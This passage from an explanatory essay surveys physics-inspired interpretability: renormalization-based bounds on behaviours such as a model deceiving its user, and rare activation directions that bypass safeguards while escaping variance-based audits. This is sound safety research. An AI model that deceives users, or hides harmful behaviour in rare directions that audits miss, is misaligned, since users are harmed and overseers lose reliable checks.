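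Every simple description of a network leaves out some detail. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to use renormalization to calculate how much that detail could matter. Mehta and Schwab's 2014 mapping between renormalization and deep learning could not do this, because it also held for untrained networks.

In renormalization, physicists track how each quantity's influence changes as they coarse-grain a system. An influence that halves at every step falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps, and one that doubles grows about a thousandfold. Physicists call quantities with shrinking influence irrelevant and those with growing influence relevant, and they can usually ignore the irrelevant ones when predicting large-scale behaviour.

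Networks may have scales of this kind too. When researchers enlarge the second networks they use to separate a model's features, a broad feature for "scientist" can split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues would choose a behaviour X to protect, such as whether a model deceives its user, and a tolerance ε. They would then divide the model's features into coarse ones, c, and fine ones, f, and try to show that

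|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings f and f′ of the fine features. If this held, nothing hidden in the fine detail could change the behaviour by more than ε, and an auditor could safely ignore it.

Nobody has yet shown such a separation of scales in a language model. Physicists can prove one for some idealised materials and particle theories, but Greenspan and colleagues do not know which measure of scale suits a network. They propose a toy model of renormalization and a general tool based on it, and leave developing both to future work. They also expect guarantees proved in toy models to weaken in realistic ones. The bounds they consider reasonably achievable are probabilistic, which is weaker than the "worst-case guarantees" in their title.

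### Narrow failures

Critics of the physicists' approach object that harmful failures are often narrow. A single odd sentence may bypass a model's safeguards, and a theory can describe the model's average behaviour accurately without predicting that failure.

Suppose one direction in a model's activations is almost always within 0.01 of zero, but reaches 50 on one prompt in a million and then triggers a harmful answer. Its average squared value is about 0.0025. If that average is 1 for other directions, any method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will discard this one. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would still give the harmful answer about 100 times a day.

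Simon and colleagues accept part of the objection. They favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case, and they expect their theory to fail in some special cases. They reply that physicists don't have to cover those cases alone, because a good theory of training would give researchers who study individual mechanisms a firmer foundation.

Greenspan and colleagues go further, since a strict bound would apply to the rare prompt as well as to typical ones. They also suggest looking for conditions under which small changes have unusually large effects, as happens near a critical point, because a model may be fragile there. But they acknowledge that some quantities, known to physicists from materials as "dangerously irrelevant", shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, so leaving them out gives the wrong answer. The direction in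 the example would be similar. The reply is sound in principle, but it won't answer the objection until someone proves a bound for a real model.

The objection applies to the biological style too. Nikankin and colleagues chose important neurons by averaging effects over a sample of 100 correctly answered problems per operation. They would almost certainly have missed a neuron that mattered for only one problem in a million.

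### How much detail an explanation needs

Simon and colleagues want a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would describe how a network's weights change during training, much as mechanics describes how a body moves under forces. It would deal mostly with coarse statistics and leave features and circuits to the biological style. They think this theory is already emerging, and they compare its present state to that of thermodynamics, which physicists developed in response to engineers' steam engines.

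Ziming Liu (2025), in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, thinks it is too early to talk about a mechanics of AI. He compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets before Kepler found laws in the records and Newton explained those laws. AI's records are still poor, he says, because most researchers measure only how well their models perform. He blames the publishing culture, which rewards results that are surprising or hold across many settings, so researchers discard observations that don't make a good story. He wants people to study toy models patiently from many angles and share incomplete results, and he started a blog to do so himself.

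Greenspan, who is trained in physics, has warned that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity and that their usual assumptions may not suit messy data from the web. The record in economics supports her. The model of random money exchange was simple and solvable, but it assumed that the total amount of money stays fixed, which is not true in a growing economy.

Two other critics, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argued in 2025 that large models are probably too complex to compress into a mechanism a person could follow. They recommended working from high-level patterns in the activations instead.

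Claims made in late 2026 about single neurons suggest the opposite. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, researchers may not need elaborate tools to separate mixed concepts, and a catalogue of parts becomes more realistic. The work on arithmetic suggests that such a catalogue would not be enough to explain how the parts work together. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important neurons in 2024, but it took further experiments to show how such neurons combine to produce a sum. Labelling a neuron is also easier than explaining it, since Nikankin's method accepted a label when a neuron's activity overlapped with a rule by 60%.

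### Easier to study than cells or markets

Neural networks are easier to measure and manipulate than the systems that physicists studied before. Biologists who test Turing's theory rarely know the diffusion rates, and geneticists needed mutant flies to work out how the stripes form. With an open model, a researcher can read every weight, switch off 28 neurons, record the result and switch them on again within minutes.

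Researchers can also repeat experiments on neural networks exactly. Bi and colleagues trained 6,500 small networks to test a single claim about grokking. In economics, Sornette's group had to wait six months to learn how its forecasts had done, and nobody can rerun the crash of October 1987 with one cause removed. Traders may also change their behaviour when they read a forecast, whereas a trained network's weights stay the same whatever anyone publishes about them.

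Liu, writing as kindxiaoming, added in January 2026 that a network is a closed system. Physicists started with things of human size, had to build microscopes and telescopes to go further, and still don't know whether their smallest particles are really the smallest. AI researchers know a network's smallest parts and the rule that changes them, so they can start at any level. He argued that, in principle, small-scale mechanisms must always be able to explain large-scale behaviour, but admitted he had no idea how to find explanations that are also simple and useful.

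When measurements are easy to make, it is also easier to find patterns that mean little. Jerpelea first saw the ring of eight directions in a simple plot of averages, then realised that the model's memory of the previous direction could have produced it. The ring disappeared from the plot when Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of direction, and finding it again took a more careful analysis. Regression on thousands of activations can likewise recover structure that a model does not use, so experiments that alter a model provide stronger evidence than those that only read from it.

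The advantages are smallest for the most widely used models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, and universities can't afford to train anything comparable. The models in this section's experiments on arithmetic and belief states had at most 70 billion parameters, and most had fewer than ten billion. Liu wants companies to release their large models or at least report what they observe in them, and he thinks academics should first use small models to work out which measurements to ask for.
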